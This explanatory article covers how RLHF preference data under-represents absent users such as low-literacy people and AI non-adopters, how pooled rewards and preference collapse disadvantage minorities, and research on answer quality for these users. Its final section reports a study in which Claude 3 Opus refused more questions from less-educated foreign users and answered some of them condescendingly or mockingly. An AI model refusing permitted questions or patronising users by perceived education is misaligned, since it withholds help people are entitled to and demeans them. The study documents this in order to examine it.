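# Aligning AI to users who are absent from its feedback data

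## How human judgments train AI models, and whose are missing

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. A model with only this training continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions like it. Developers turn it into an assistant by tuning it on people's judgments of its answers. This tuning is a large part of alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people want.

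The human judgments used to train AI models come from annotators, whom a company pays or invites to judge answers, and from customers, whose requests and ratings the company keeps. Most of these people read and write comfortably, are online and already use AI. An *absent user* is a person who uses or could use an AI model but belongs to a group that supplied few or none of the judgments used to train it. Examples are a retired machinist who has never opened a chatbot and a smallholder who owns a phone but cannot read the messages on it. People with little literacy, schooling or money are especially likely to be absent.

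How much an absence matters depends on where in the training human judgment enters, and on how far a small number of judgments travels.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

The best-documented procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes each step.

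The developers began with GPT-3, a model that could only continue text. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 training prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. These comparisons are called preference data.

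The developers then fitted a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between that number and human choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the two responses' scores affects the predicted choice. If 73 out of 100 people choose A, that difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. An even split gives a difference of zero, whether everyone is indifferent or two camps flatly disagree. Fitting the network means adjusting it to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible.

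In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 more prompts, all from customers, and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then shifted the language model towards high-scoring answers. It also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point, because optimising hard for a learned score tends to produce answers that score well but read badly. At this stage the reward model's scores replaced human ratings for every prompt, including prompts from people unlike any of the contractors.

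Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In the view of such contractors, tuning on the judgments of about forty people did more to improve the answers than making the model a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and the researchers themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values.

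Customers also influenced the training, because most of the prompts for the comparisons came from users of an OpenAI web interface. Over 96% of the whole dataset was in English. A contractor who ranked answers to a stranger's request had to guess what the stranger wanted. Some people could therefore be missing from the group that judged the answers or from the group that asked the questions.

### Where judgment enters newer methods

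Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need a separate reward model. It treats the language model's own probabilities as an implied reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which measures on a logarithmic scale how much more likely the tuned model $\pi$ is than the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $\beta$ as a strength setting. Training widens the gap in this reward between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. The method saves computing, but it uses the same human comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it does not change whose judgments the model learns from.

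Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in 2022, replaces some human feedback with written principles. People write a list of rules, and a model criticises and revises its own answers to fit them. A model then also picks which of two answers fits the rules better. In that first version, the model judged only harmlessness, and human annotators still compared answers for helpfulness. Human judgment came from these annotators and from the few people who wrote the rules, so an absent user's interests depend partly on whether the rule writers thought of them.

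AI-generated feedback replaces the human annotator with a model, which can judge any quality the developer specifies. Human judgment then enters through the model's training, its instructions, and any human labels the developer checks it against. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) built such a judge on OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort answers by the values they express. It agreed with their hand labels 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the value. To check whether a judge predicts a group's preferences, a developer needs labels from that group, and these don't exist if nobody has asked its members.

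### How a person comes to be missing

The clearest case of absence from feedback data is a person no one recruited. Companies and researchers find annotators through freelance marketplaces, data-labelling firms and survey platforms, all of which work over the internet. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, estimated that 2.2 billion people, roughly a quarter of humanity, were offline in 2025.

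Usage is a second filter, because developers study the logs of their own products and collect ratings inside them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), an analysis of whose values the method transmits, credits OpenAI with a real gain in diversity once all its users, in 193 countries by January 2024, could give feedback. That gain was geographical, and people still had to be users to give ratings. Anthropic's study of 81,000 people has the same limit, since it asked existing Claude users what they want from AI. A sample that large nearly eliminates random error but does not correct for the exclusion of non-users. People absent from the logs cannot rate answers, and they also have less influence on which prompts are rated, because many of those prompts come from the logs.

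Other people could be recruited but do not read or write well enough to do the usual task. In that task, the annotator reads several passages on the same subject, holds them in mind, picks the best and often writes a sentence to explain why. UNESCO counted 739 million adults without basic literacy in 2024, and many more can read a road sign or a text message but would struggle to compare four paragraphs about a pension. Better recruitment helps these people only if someone also replaces the written task, for instance with a spoken one.

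Finally, a person can pass every filter and still have little effect on the model. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons mostly reflects the majority's choices, and a few dissenting ones barely change it. Outsiders can easily miss this because the dataset's documentation can truthfully list the person's group as included.

The same person may be missing in all of these ways at once. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. More money for recruitment won't remove a literacy barrier, and an easier task won't help a group that has nineteen people in a sample of fifteen hundred.

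### Who the annotators have been

OpenAI's researchers worried from the start about who their labellers were. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of the technique to language models, includes a voluntary survey of 21 labellers. They came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. The paper argues that a model's labellers should include members of the groups it will affect.

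OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the marketplace Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI, and nineteen of them answered a demographic survey. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares the results with those of other early projects. About three quarters of the nineteen were under 35. The group was less Western than critics of RLHF often assume, with 22% living in the Philippines, 22% in Bangladesh and 17% in the United States. It was more uniform in education, as ten had an undergraduate degree, seven had a graduate degree and two had no university degree.

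These figures are tiny and four years old, and they remain in use largely because OpenAI has disclosed so little since. OpenAI also selected the contractors with a test of how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted harmful text. It evidently hoped that a well-chosen annotator could judge on behalf of others.

There is some evidence that such judgments carry over to new people. Ouyang and colleagues hired more contractors, who had neither produced training data nor taken the test. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. The researchers also split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. The small gap suggests that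 the models did not overfit much to individual labellers. But both results provide little evidence about absent users, because the new contractors came from the same vendors as the original team, and the left-out groups were drawn from the same forty people as the training groups.

PRISM was the first serious attempt to collect feedback from a wider pool of people. In late 2023 Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant filled in a survey about themselves and was then asked to hold six conversations with AI models from a set of 21. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider. Each score is linked to the participant's profile, so other researchers can study which kinds of people preferred which answers.

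The participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38, which did not include India, China, Nigeria, Pakistan or Bangladesh. All had to be fluent in English and to use a laptop or desktop computer, since the task did not work on phones. The computer requirement excludes most people who can only get online by phone. About 59% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 19 people, just over 1%, had no more than primary schooling. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still skews White, Western and educated.

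The researchers drew panels of 100 from the US participants, used each panel's average ratings to choose one AI model for everyone, and measured how well that model suited different parts of the population. All-male panels tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by mixed panels. Compared with representative panels, all-White panels appeared to choose slightly better for the population on average, but worse for people who were not White. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore have judged the all-White panels better.

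PRISM also has little data on some groups. Model rankings shifted by region, with one model rising seven places among African participants and another falling seven among Asian participants. But only 118 participants were born in Africa, most of them South African, and 60 in Asia, and Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 produce noisy rankings. The panels varied by sex, ethnicity and age. A panel of 100 people with primary schooling would have been impossible because the dataset included only nineteen.

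### A larger dataset, and a problem with the answers on offer

In 2025 Meta tried again on a larger scale. Its Community Alignment dataset, described by Zhang and colleagues, holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A labelling firm hired the annotators at $28 to $90 an hour, at rates it set in advance by country and education level. The project was well funded and its creators wanted a broad sample, but the annotators' education profile shows how hard it is to recruit one.

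| Country | Annotators | Completed post-secondary education or more | Secondary school at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 74.1% | 16.6% |
| France | 505 | 77.4% | 6.5% |
| India | 1,192 | 81.7% | 14.9% |
| Italy | 531 | 74.5% | 15.8% |
| United States | 672 | 77.1% | 8.2% |

The figure for India stands out because most adults there have no post-secondary education. The right-hand column also combines people who finished secondary school with people who never attended one.

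These gaps had several causes. The target population was people who already use generative AI in each country, so even a perfect match would have left out non-users. Annotators in every country needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the firm's staff audited written explanations in English. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that many needed help by live video call. Education was the hardest trait to balance, and when Zhang and colleagues created demographically balanced subsets, they matched on age, gender and ethnicity but not education. They warn against treating those subsets as fully representative.

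Their main finding concerns a different gap, which would remain even if recruitment were perfect. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, matching each sample to the national population on education as well as age, gender and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four written replies. Three of the replies reflected different values, mostly along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious to secular and rational, and the other from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models.

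Participants' values varied widely in every country, but the models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive region, which covered only 41% of participants' own scores. When asked for four answers, a model gave no traditional one, or no survival-oriented one, in 60 to 80% of cases. Some models moved the other way in Hindi. Suppose a grieving user would welcome a reply that speaks to her faith. If all four candidates are secular, her choice records only which secular reply she minded least, and no later analysis can recover what she wanted.

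Zhang and colleagues instructed a single model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values, so that each answer makes a similar one less likely. The share of answer sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%. When they fine-tuned models towards traditional or survival values on ordinary answer sets, the tuned model beat the original in 47 to 65% of comparisons. With the diverse sets, it won 70 to 88%. An AI judge both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences, but not whether real people with those values would be happier with the answers. A result about values also does not by itself show how participants with little schooling fared. It does mean that when previously absent users are asked for feedback,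 they may find that none of the answers on offer reflects their values.

### People who do not use chat models

All these projects drew on people who were comfortable with online work. In *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) instead sought out non-adopters, whom they define as people who never use AI chat systems or use them only once every couple of months.

To see how many non-adopters reach an ordinary annotation pool, researchers recruited 500 people in the United States through Prolific in September 2025, with no filter. Fewer than 5% had never used a chat model. Among all US adults, 66% had never used ChatGPT, according to a June 2025 Pew Research Center report. The contrast is somewhat inflated because Pew's figure can include people who use other chat models. The share of never-users has also very probably fallen since the report, as the share of adults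 who had tried ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. Even if the share of never-users had halved, it would still be about seven times the share in the Prolific sample.

The study centres on 23 interviews by video call with people aged 19 to 67 in nine states. Fourteen had never used a chat model, and 19 were women, partly because many of the men the researchers approached already used chatbots. Few of those interviewed objected to AI on principle. Many described learning new technology as slow, painful and dependent on help that had not come; one woman's sister had promised to show her ChatGPT but never did. Zhou and colleagues note that typing and reading on a screen put some people off. They also note that long-winded answers are an obstacle for people who speak English as a second language, and the length of answers is a trait that preference tuning sets.

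The interviewees described practical problems, such as understanding how insurance, immigration rules and pensions applied to them, uploading a document, or booking through a dentist's website. One had dropped out of a nursing degree because she was not comfortable using the computer. More than half brought up domestic work, including the planning needed to work out whose schedules fit together and who has to be told.

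The researchers then ran a survey of 230 people on Prolific, 136 non-adopters and 94 regular users. Participants without a two-year degree were almost three times less likely to be regular users than those with professional degrees. Rural residents were 40% less likely than urban ones, and women 30% less likely than men. Each participant also picked the three most important tasks in their life from a list of ten. Non-adopters were over four times as likely as regular users to pick physical tasks such as cleaning, cooking and yard work, and 60% more likely to pick caring for others. Regular users more often picked creative work, reading and writing, and navigating technology, which are also common tasks in AI research and testing.

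The result for physical tasks is strong (z = 6.13). The result for caring is much weaker (z = 2.35), and with ten tasks compared, a difference of that size could well be chance. People who spend their days cooking and cleaning may ignore chatbots because chatbots can't do physical chores. If so, their priorities explain why they stay away but don't reveal a neglected demand. Zhou and colleagues answer that household work has a large mental component, and their interviews support this with examples such as coordinating a decorating job within a budget and making a timetable for pupils from two different grades. The survey question did not separate planning from physical work, so it cannot show whether these people have a neglected demand for chatbots.

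In 15 pilot sessions before the interviews, people who had never used a chat model found it very hard to imagine what they might ask one, and giving them examples steered them towards those uses. The researchers stopped asking about AI and instead asked what caused the most trouble in daily life. Anyone who tries to bring non-users into preference data will meet the same difficulty, because a comparison task starts from a request that somebody already knew how to make.

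Zhou and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that every participant in their study was in the United States, spoke English and could use a computer or phone well enough to take part. The survey also included only 38 people who had never used chat models, because 98 of its 136 non-adopters used them every few months. At most one of the 230 respondents had not finished high school.

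## What training does when a group's preferences are missing

A model answers everyone who writes to it, including people from groups that never judged its answers. The answers these users get depend on how training turns other people's votes into rewards, and those rewards into answers. A reader can work through both steps by hand for a single question with two possible answers.

### From votes to answers

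Write $d = r_A - r_B$ for the difference in reward, so that the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Suppose a share $p$ of the annotators who see this pair choose A. The fitted $d$ is the one that maximises

$$p \ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

The slope of this expression is $p - 1/(1+e^{-d})$. It reaches zero when the predicted probability equals the observed share, which gives

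$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It makes no difference which annotators chose A, because the result depends only on the pooled share $p$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

In the tuning step, a number called $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best balance of reward and penalty multiplies the starting odds of the two answers by a factor that depends on the reward difference:

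$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the reward can pull the model from where it started. Combining the two formulas shows that the factor equals the odds of the vote, $p/(1-p)$, raised to the power $1/\beta$. Training leaves the vote odds unchanged at $\beta = 1$, squares them at $\beta = 0.5$, and raises them to the tenth power at $\beta = 0.1$.

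### Two groups and one question

Suppose someone asks how to claim a benefit. Answer A is a long written explanation, and answer B is a short, conversational reply. In this invented example, literate users prefer A 80% of the time and low-literacy users prefer it 10% of the time. The starting model gives both answers equally often.

| Literate to low-literacy annotators | Share preferring A | Reward difference | A's share after tuning, β = 0.5 | A's share after tuning, β = 0.1 |
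|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 45% | −0.20 | 40% | 12% |
| 80 : 20 | 66% | +0.66 | 79% | 99.9% |
| 95 : 5 | 76.5% | +1.18 | 91% | over 99.99% |

Each group's preferences are the same in every row, and only the mix of annotators changes. With equal groups, B wins narrowly. With 95 literate annotators for every 5 low-literacy ones, A wins easily, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the tuned model gives the long text about 91% of the time.

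The preferred answer changes when literate annotators pass 57% of the pool, so low-literacy users would need about 43% of the votes to get the answer that suits them. If they make up only 20% of the population, even a perfectly representative pool produces the middle row, and the model mostly gives them text they struggle to read. If the two groups are equal in size, literate users usually get the short reply that most of them like less. Averaging over a representative pool removes the error that comes from a skewed one, but giving everyone the same answer still serves one group badly.

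The votes also leave out how much each person gains or loses. Suppose a literate reader gets 10 units of benefit from the long text and 8 from the short reply, while a low-literacy user gets nothing from the long text and 8 from the short reply. In a population that is 70% literate, the short reply gives more benefit on average, 8 units against 7, but the long text wins the vote with 59%. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) finds a further distortion in a simplified mathematical model: pooled fitting gives less weight to people who strongly favour one answer. Someone who already picks B almost every time can't show a stronger need by picking it more often.

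Some developers also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. If three annotators drawn from the 95:5 pool judge every pair and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, A's share rises from 76.5% to 86%.

There is less direct experimental evidence on pooling than mathematical analysis of it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues in which the demographic make-up of the annotators changed the tuned model's behaviour. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, which wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model matched one group's choices 56% of the time and each of the other groups' about 41% of the time. Because the groups were the same size, this gap can't come from one outnumbering the others. The pooled model's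 overall accuracy was also only 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Preference collapse

Tuning can further weaken a minority preference, even when the reward model reflects the population perfectly. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", where the minority preference has almost no effect on the tuned model.

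A small $\beta$ is one cause. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers and the model starts out equally likely to give either, training it to the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ makes it give the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues focus on the starting model. Even at $\beta = 1$, tuning multiplies the starting model's odds by the vote odds, so the result matches the vote only if the starting model gave both answers equally often. In the earlier example of equal groups, where B has 55% of the vote, suppose the starting model writes the long text 99 times out of 100. After tuning, it still does so almost 99% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 93% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. A much smaller $\beta$ would let B win, but would nearly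 eliminate the answer that 45% of people prefer.

The researchers looked for such imbalances in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated pairs of answers and compared their probabilities under the starting model. In most pairs, one answer was vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect length is partly responsible, since a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts and falls quickly as the text grows. The comparison probably exaggerates the imbalance between kinds of answer, because it is between exact wordings, and a long explanation can be worded in many more ways than a short one.

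Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers. The model then maximises $r(y) - \log \pi(y)$, and the best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. For two answers, these probabilities exactly match the share of votes each received. Applied directly, the method made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text and raised its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is, from about 7 to 2,344. The researchers therefore limited the bonus to answers to which the starting model already gave a reasonably high probability. This version reduced the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

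Along with the improvement, the average answer in the Llama comparison behind the 29% figure more than doubled in length, and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. Longer answers could easily cancel the benefit for absent users who read with difficulty. The limit also relies on the starting model to identify natural text, so a spoken style that is rare in that model's training data might not qualify for the bonus.

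Slocum and colleagues similarly split the penalty in two, so that a developer can control the variety of answers separately from their closeness to the starting model. Their models worked best at intermediate settings, short of full proportionality. One likely reason is that some disagreement is error, and leaning towards the majority filters it out. The formula also doesn't always lead to collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that whether the ideal tuned model is narrower than human opinion depends on the reward, the starting model and the human responses used for comparison.

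Matching the vote makes most sense for questions of opinion, where readers may benefit from hearing a range of views. It is a poor solution when some people cannot read the long text. With equal groups, a perfectly matched model would give everyone, including them, that text 45% of the time. They need a model that answers differently depending on who is asking, which is the aim of personalised rewards. Reweighting and MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains for the worst-served group, instead change how much each group counts in training.

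### The overlap condition

All these calculations assume that the developer has some votes from each group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use ideas from medical statistics to work out when data can support predictions about unobserved choices. A patient in a drug trial receives either the drug or the placebo, so doctors never see how the same patient would have fared with the other. Similarly, an annotator reveals a preference only about the prompt and answers they were shown.

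One condition for predicting the unseen choices is overlap. If $c$ stands for a user's characteristics, $x$ for a prompt and $y, y'$ for two answers, overlap requires

$$0 < P(x, y, y' \mid c) < 1$$

for every combination. In plain terms, every kind of user must have some chance of judging every kind of material. A group with no annotators fails the condition outright. A group that is present can fail it too. Suppose low-literacy annotators judge only answers about crop prices, while graduates judge only answers about pensions. The dataset then includes both groups but has no evidence of how a low-literacy user would like a pension explained.

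No dataset can contain every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar relax the condition to require only that the data include every combination of text features, such as topic, tone and length. Their example bears directly on low-literacy users. Complete answers tend to be long, so answers that are both short and complete are rare. If almost every short answer in the data is incomplete, a reward model can't separate a dislike of brevity from a dislike of missing information. It may then give a low score to an answer that is both short and complete.

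This problem easily goes unnoticed when a model is tested only on examples that resemble its training data. In one experiment, researchers trained reward models on answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and varied the correlation between the two scores. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples that resembled the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples where the two qualities conflicted, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

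A second experiment varied how often simulated users judged prompts that matched what they cared about, either helpfulness or harmlessness. When users judged only matching prompts, all three models tested predicted their choices on the other type of prompt with just under 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. One model was designed to ignore the link between user and prompt type, but it did no better than the others in this case. Accuracy improved for all three once some users judged prompts of both types. A better algorithm can make more use of a small overlap between users and prompt types, but some overlap has to be in the data.

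The setting is artificial, and helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more sharply than the tastes of two groups of readers usually do. But collecting feedback usually creates the same kind of link, because users judge the answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would ideally assign prompts and answers at random across a representative population. They note that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Predictions about a missing group can still be right if its members want the same things as everyone else.

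### Missing annotators and missing prompts

According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model must generalize to new answers, new prompts and people outside the sample. An absent user may depend on all three, but missing people and missing prompts cause different errors.

Suppose a low-literacy user dictates a question about a pension, and a graduate later ranks the answers. The data then includes the user's question, but the ranking reflects the judgment of someone with different needs. More rankings from graduates will make the estimate of graduates' preferences more precise without bringing it closer to what the user wants. A developer can correct this error by having different people rank the same answers.

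Suppose nobody in the data has asked how to receive a payment on a phone shared with a neighbour. The reward model must extrapolate from questions that look similar, perhaps about banking apps, whose users mostly have their own phones. New annotators won't help if they judge only the old prompts. Someone has to collect the missing questions, and the pilot sessions with non-adopters showed that this is hard.

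Routine checks are poor at detecting either gap. In the 95 : 5 pool, a reward model that always favours the long text correctly predicts 76.5% of new votes from the same pool, but its accuracy is 80% for literate users and 10% for low-literacy users. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model can be highly accurate on held-out data and still fail systematically for some prompts or for a minority of raters. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticises tests built on fixed datasets, which cover too few prompts to show how a reward model handles unfamiliar ones.

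### When extrapolation is harmless

Extrapolation does no harm where the absent group shares the preferences of the people who supplied the data. A child's correct dose of a medicine does not depend on whether the parent can read. If annotators reward the right dose and penalise the wrong one, their judgments also protect parents who gave no feedback. The same is true of arithmetic, deadlines and scam warnings.

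Studies across languages support this, though they test a change of language, not of schooling. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), reward models trained on English preferences scored higher on average in other languages than models trained in those languages. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) also found consistent transfer, but among languages with relatively plentiful data, and it predicts less transfer on tasks tied to a particular culture. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that much of the gain from reinforcement learning in one language carries over to others, but less so to Swahili and Telugu. Training on other groups' preferences can therefore help an absent group, even if the benefit is smallest for speakers of languages with little data.

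Problems arise from features of answers on which the groups differ. The most obvious is length, because a reward model may learn that people prefer longer answers and apply this to users for whom every extra paragraph is an obstacle. Another is register, or how formal and technical an answer is. A third is the resources an answer requires. The right dose of a medicine is the same for everyone, but to measure it with an oral syringe, check the leaflet and call the surgery, a user needs a syringe, the ability to read and phone credit. An annotator who has all three may not notice that the answer requires them. These differences can add up. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a user with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style gets a poor match on all three.

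A user could try to avoid these problems by stating her needs in the prompt. Zhou and Li (2026) tested in *RMGAP* whether reward models respond to such cues. For each of 1,097 requests, they had AI models write four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality and other traits, then write a prompt for each answer that made it the best choice. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models ranked the right answer first only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The prompts and answers were synthetic, so the figure is not an error rate for real users. But it suggests that clearly asking for plain language offers only partial protection, and many absent users would not know to ask.

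### Judging on behalf of others

A developer might instead ask literate annotators to imagine what a low-literacy user would prefer. This is cheap and needs no new recruitment, and OpenAI relied on a similar idea when it screened its contractors for sensitivity to other groups' preferences. Asking annotators to do this works only if they can predict preferences they do not share.

*Whose Preferences?* (2024) offers a test of this ability. Annotators judged whether pairs of sentences received unfair treatment, first by their own standards and then as they thought the average American would judge. By their own standards, annotators without a high-school education had 0.56 times the odds of answering "not unfair" compared with those who had at least a bachelor's degree. In the second task the ratio was 0.46, although the gap should have closed if both groups had known what the average American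 thinks. Annotators' own education still influenced their answers when they were asked to speak for others. This is only indirect evidence about imagining a low-literacy user, because the task concerned an average person rather than a specific group.

Even doctors, who meet their patients, can disagree with them about their health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. In *A cross-sectional analysis of health literacy*, family doctors sorted patients into three levels and agreed with the patients' own reports in 38% of cases. They rated literacy lower than the patients did in 39% of cases and higher in 23%. Doctor and patient agreed that literacy was inadequate in only 4% of cases. Self-reports can also be wrong, so not every disagreement is the doctor's mistake.

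Most of the physicians interviewed for *Greek medical professionals approaches and understanding of health literacy* admitted misjudging patients, commonly by overestimating how much they understood. One obstetrician said that many people are very good at hiding whether they understand. Because physicians both overestimate and underestimate patients, a developer cannot correct for these errors by telling annotators to assume a lower reading level. Disagreement also appears to be greater for the patients who most need a good proxy. *Low health literacy is associated with patient–clinician discrepancy in the perceived severity* (Nuernberger, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) compared how 257 adults in a German emergency department and their clinicians rated the seriousness of the patients' conditions. Low health literacy was associated with larger differences between the two ratings.

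Proxies still have a role, because people can prefer a bad answer. A low-literacy user may like a friendly reply that gives the wrong dose. A pharmacist will catch that error but is a poor judge of whether the user can follow the reply. It would make sense for experts to judge accuracy and for the users themselves to judge clarity, length and practicality.

How acceptable proxies are also depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. If annotators only extend the designers' judgment, who they are hardly matters as long as they apply it faithfully. If they provide evidence about what people want, a proxy is acceptable to the extent that its predictions are accurate. If they have some authority over how the model should behave, even a perfectly accurate proxy is not enough, because the people affected have had no part in the decision.

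## Answer quality for users with little schooling, limited English or non-standard dialects

A model tuned to suit literate annotators may answer the same question worse when a person with little schooling asks it. Researchers have tested this by telling the model who is asking or by changing how the request is written. In most of the experiments, researchers or AI models wrote the requests for these users. The results therefore show how models react to signs that a user belongs to a group, and are weaker evidence of how well models answer the group's real members.

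### Biographies placed before questions

The best-known experiment is in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, all of which are now old. The experiment put a short biography before multiple-choice questions and recorded whether each model answered correctly, answered wrongly or chose no answer. The questions were the 817 in TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. In a control run, the models saw the questions alone.

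One biography described Jimmy, who came from a small town in Texas, had little schooling and fixed old cars. Another described Alexei, who came from a Russian village, liked fishing and wrote in broken English. Their educated counterparts were a Harvard-trained neuroscientist and an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English was imperfect. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less-educated users than in the control run. On SciQ, only Claude showed a clear drop. Accuracy fell most for users with both little education and limited English.

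Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less-educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% in the control run. It refused less-educated Americans 3.0% of the time and highly educated foreigners 3.8%, so neither little schooling nor foreign origin made much difference by itself. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama refused less-educated foreigners about as often as in the control run.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less-educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. The percentage appears to cover refusals only, in which case it comes to about 5% of Claude's answers to less-educated foreign users. In some of these replies, Claude seems to have mistaken the user's biography for its own. Asked about a type of egg, it replied in the first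 person as a country dweller with little schooling.

The biographies of Jimmy and the neuroscientist differ in much more than education, so the researchers wrote further pairs in which only education changed, keeping the hobbies and interests the same and the language very similar. The table gives the share of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
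|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy was about 25 points lower for the less-educated Iranian than for the educated one, but the gap between the two Americans was only about 2 points. GPT-4 showed no significant education effect on either test. Llama did badly with all four of these biographies, and worse for the educated American than for the less-educated one, so education alone does not explain its errors. With biographies based on those of real PhD students, Llama did slightly better than with no biography. With another set of biographies, GPT-4's accuracy on SciQ was lower for less-educated users from the United States, Iran and China, by about three points at most.

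Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people don't usually introduce themselves before asking a question, and that the model-written user biographies in their experiment may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect. They are still concerned because assistants now store facts about users and carry them into later conversations. They suggest that human feedback may be part of the cause, because annotators with little expertise may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and because training may teach a model to withhold answers that could mislead. They could not test either explanation because they compared only finished models.

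### The same test on later models

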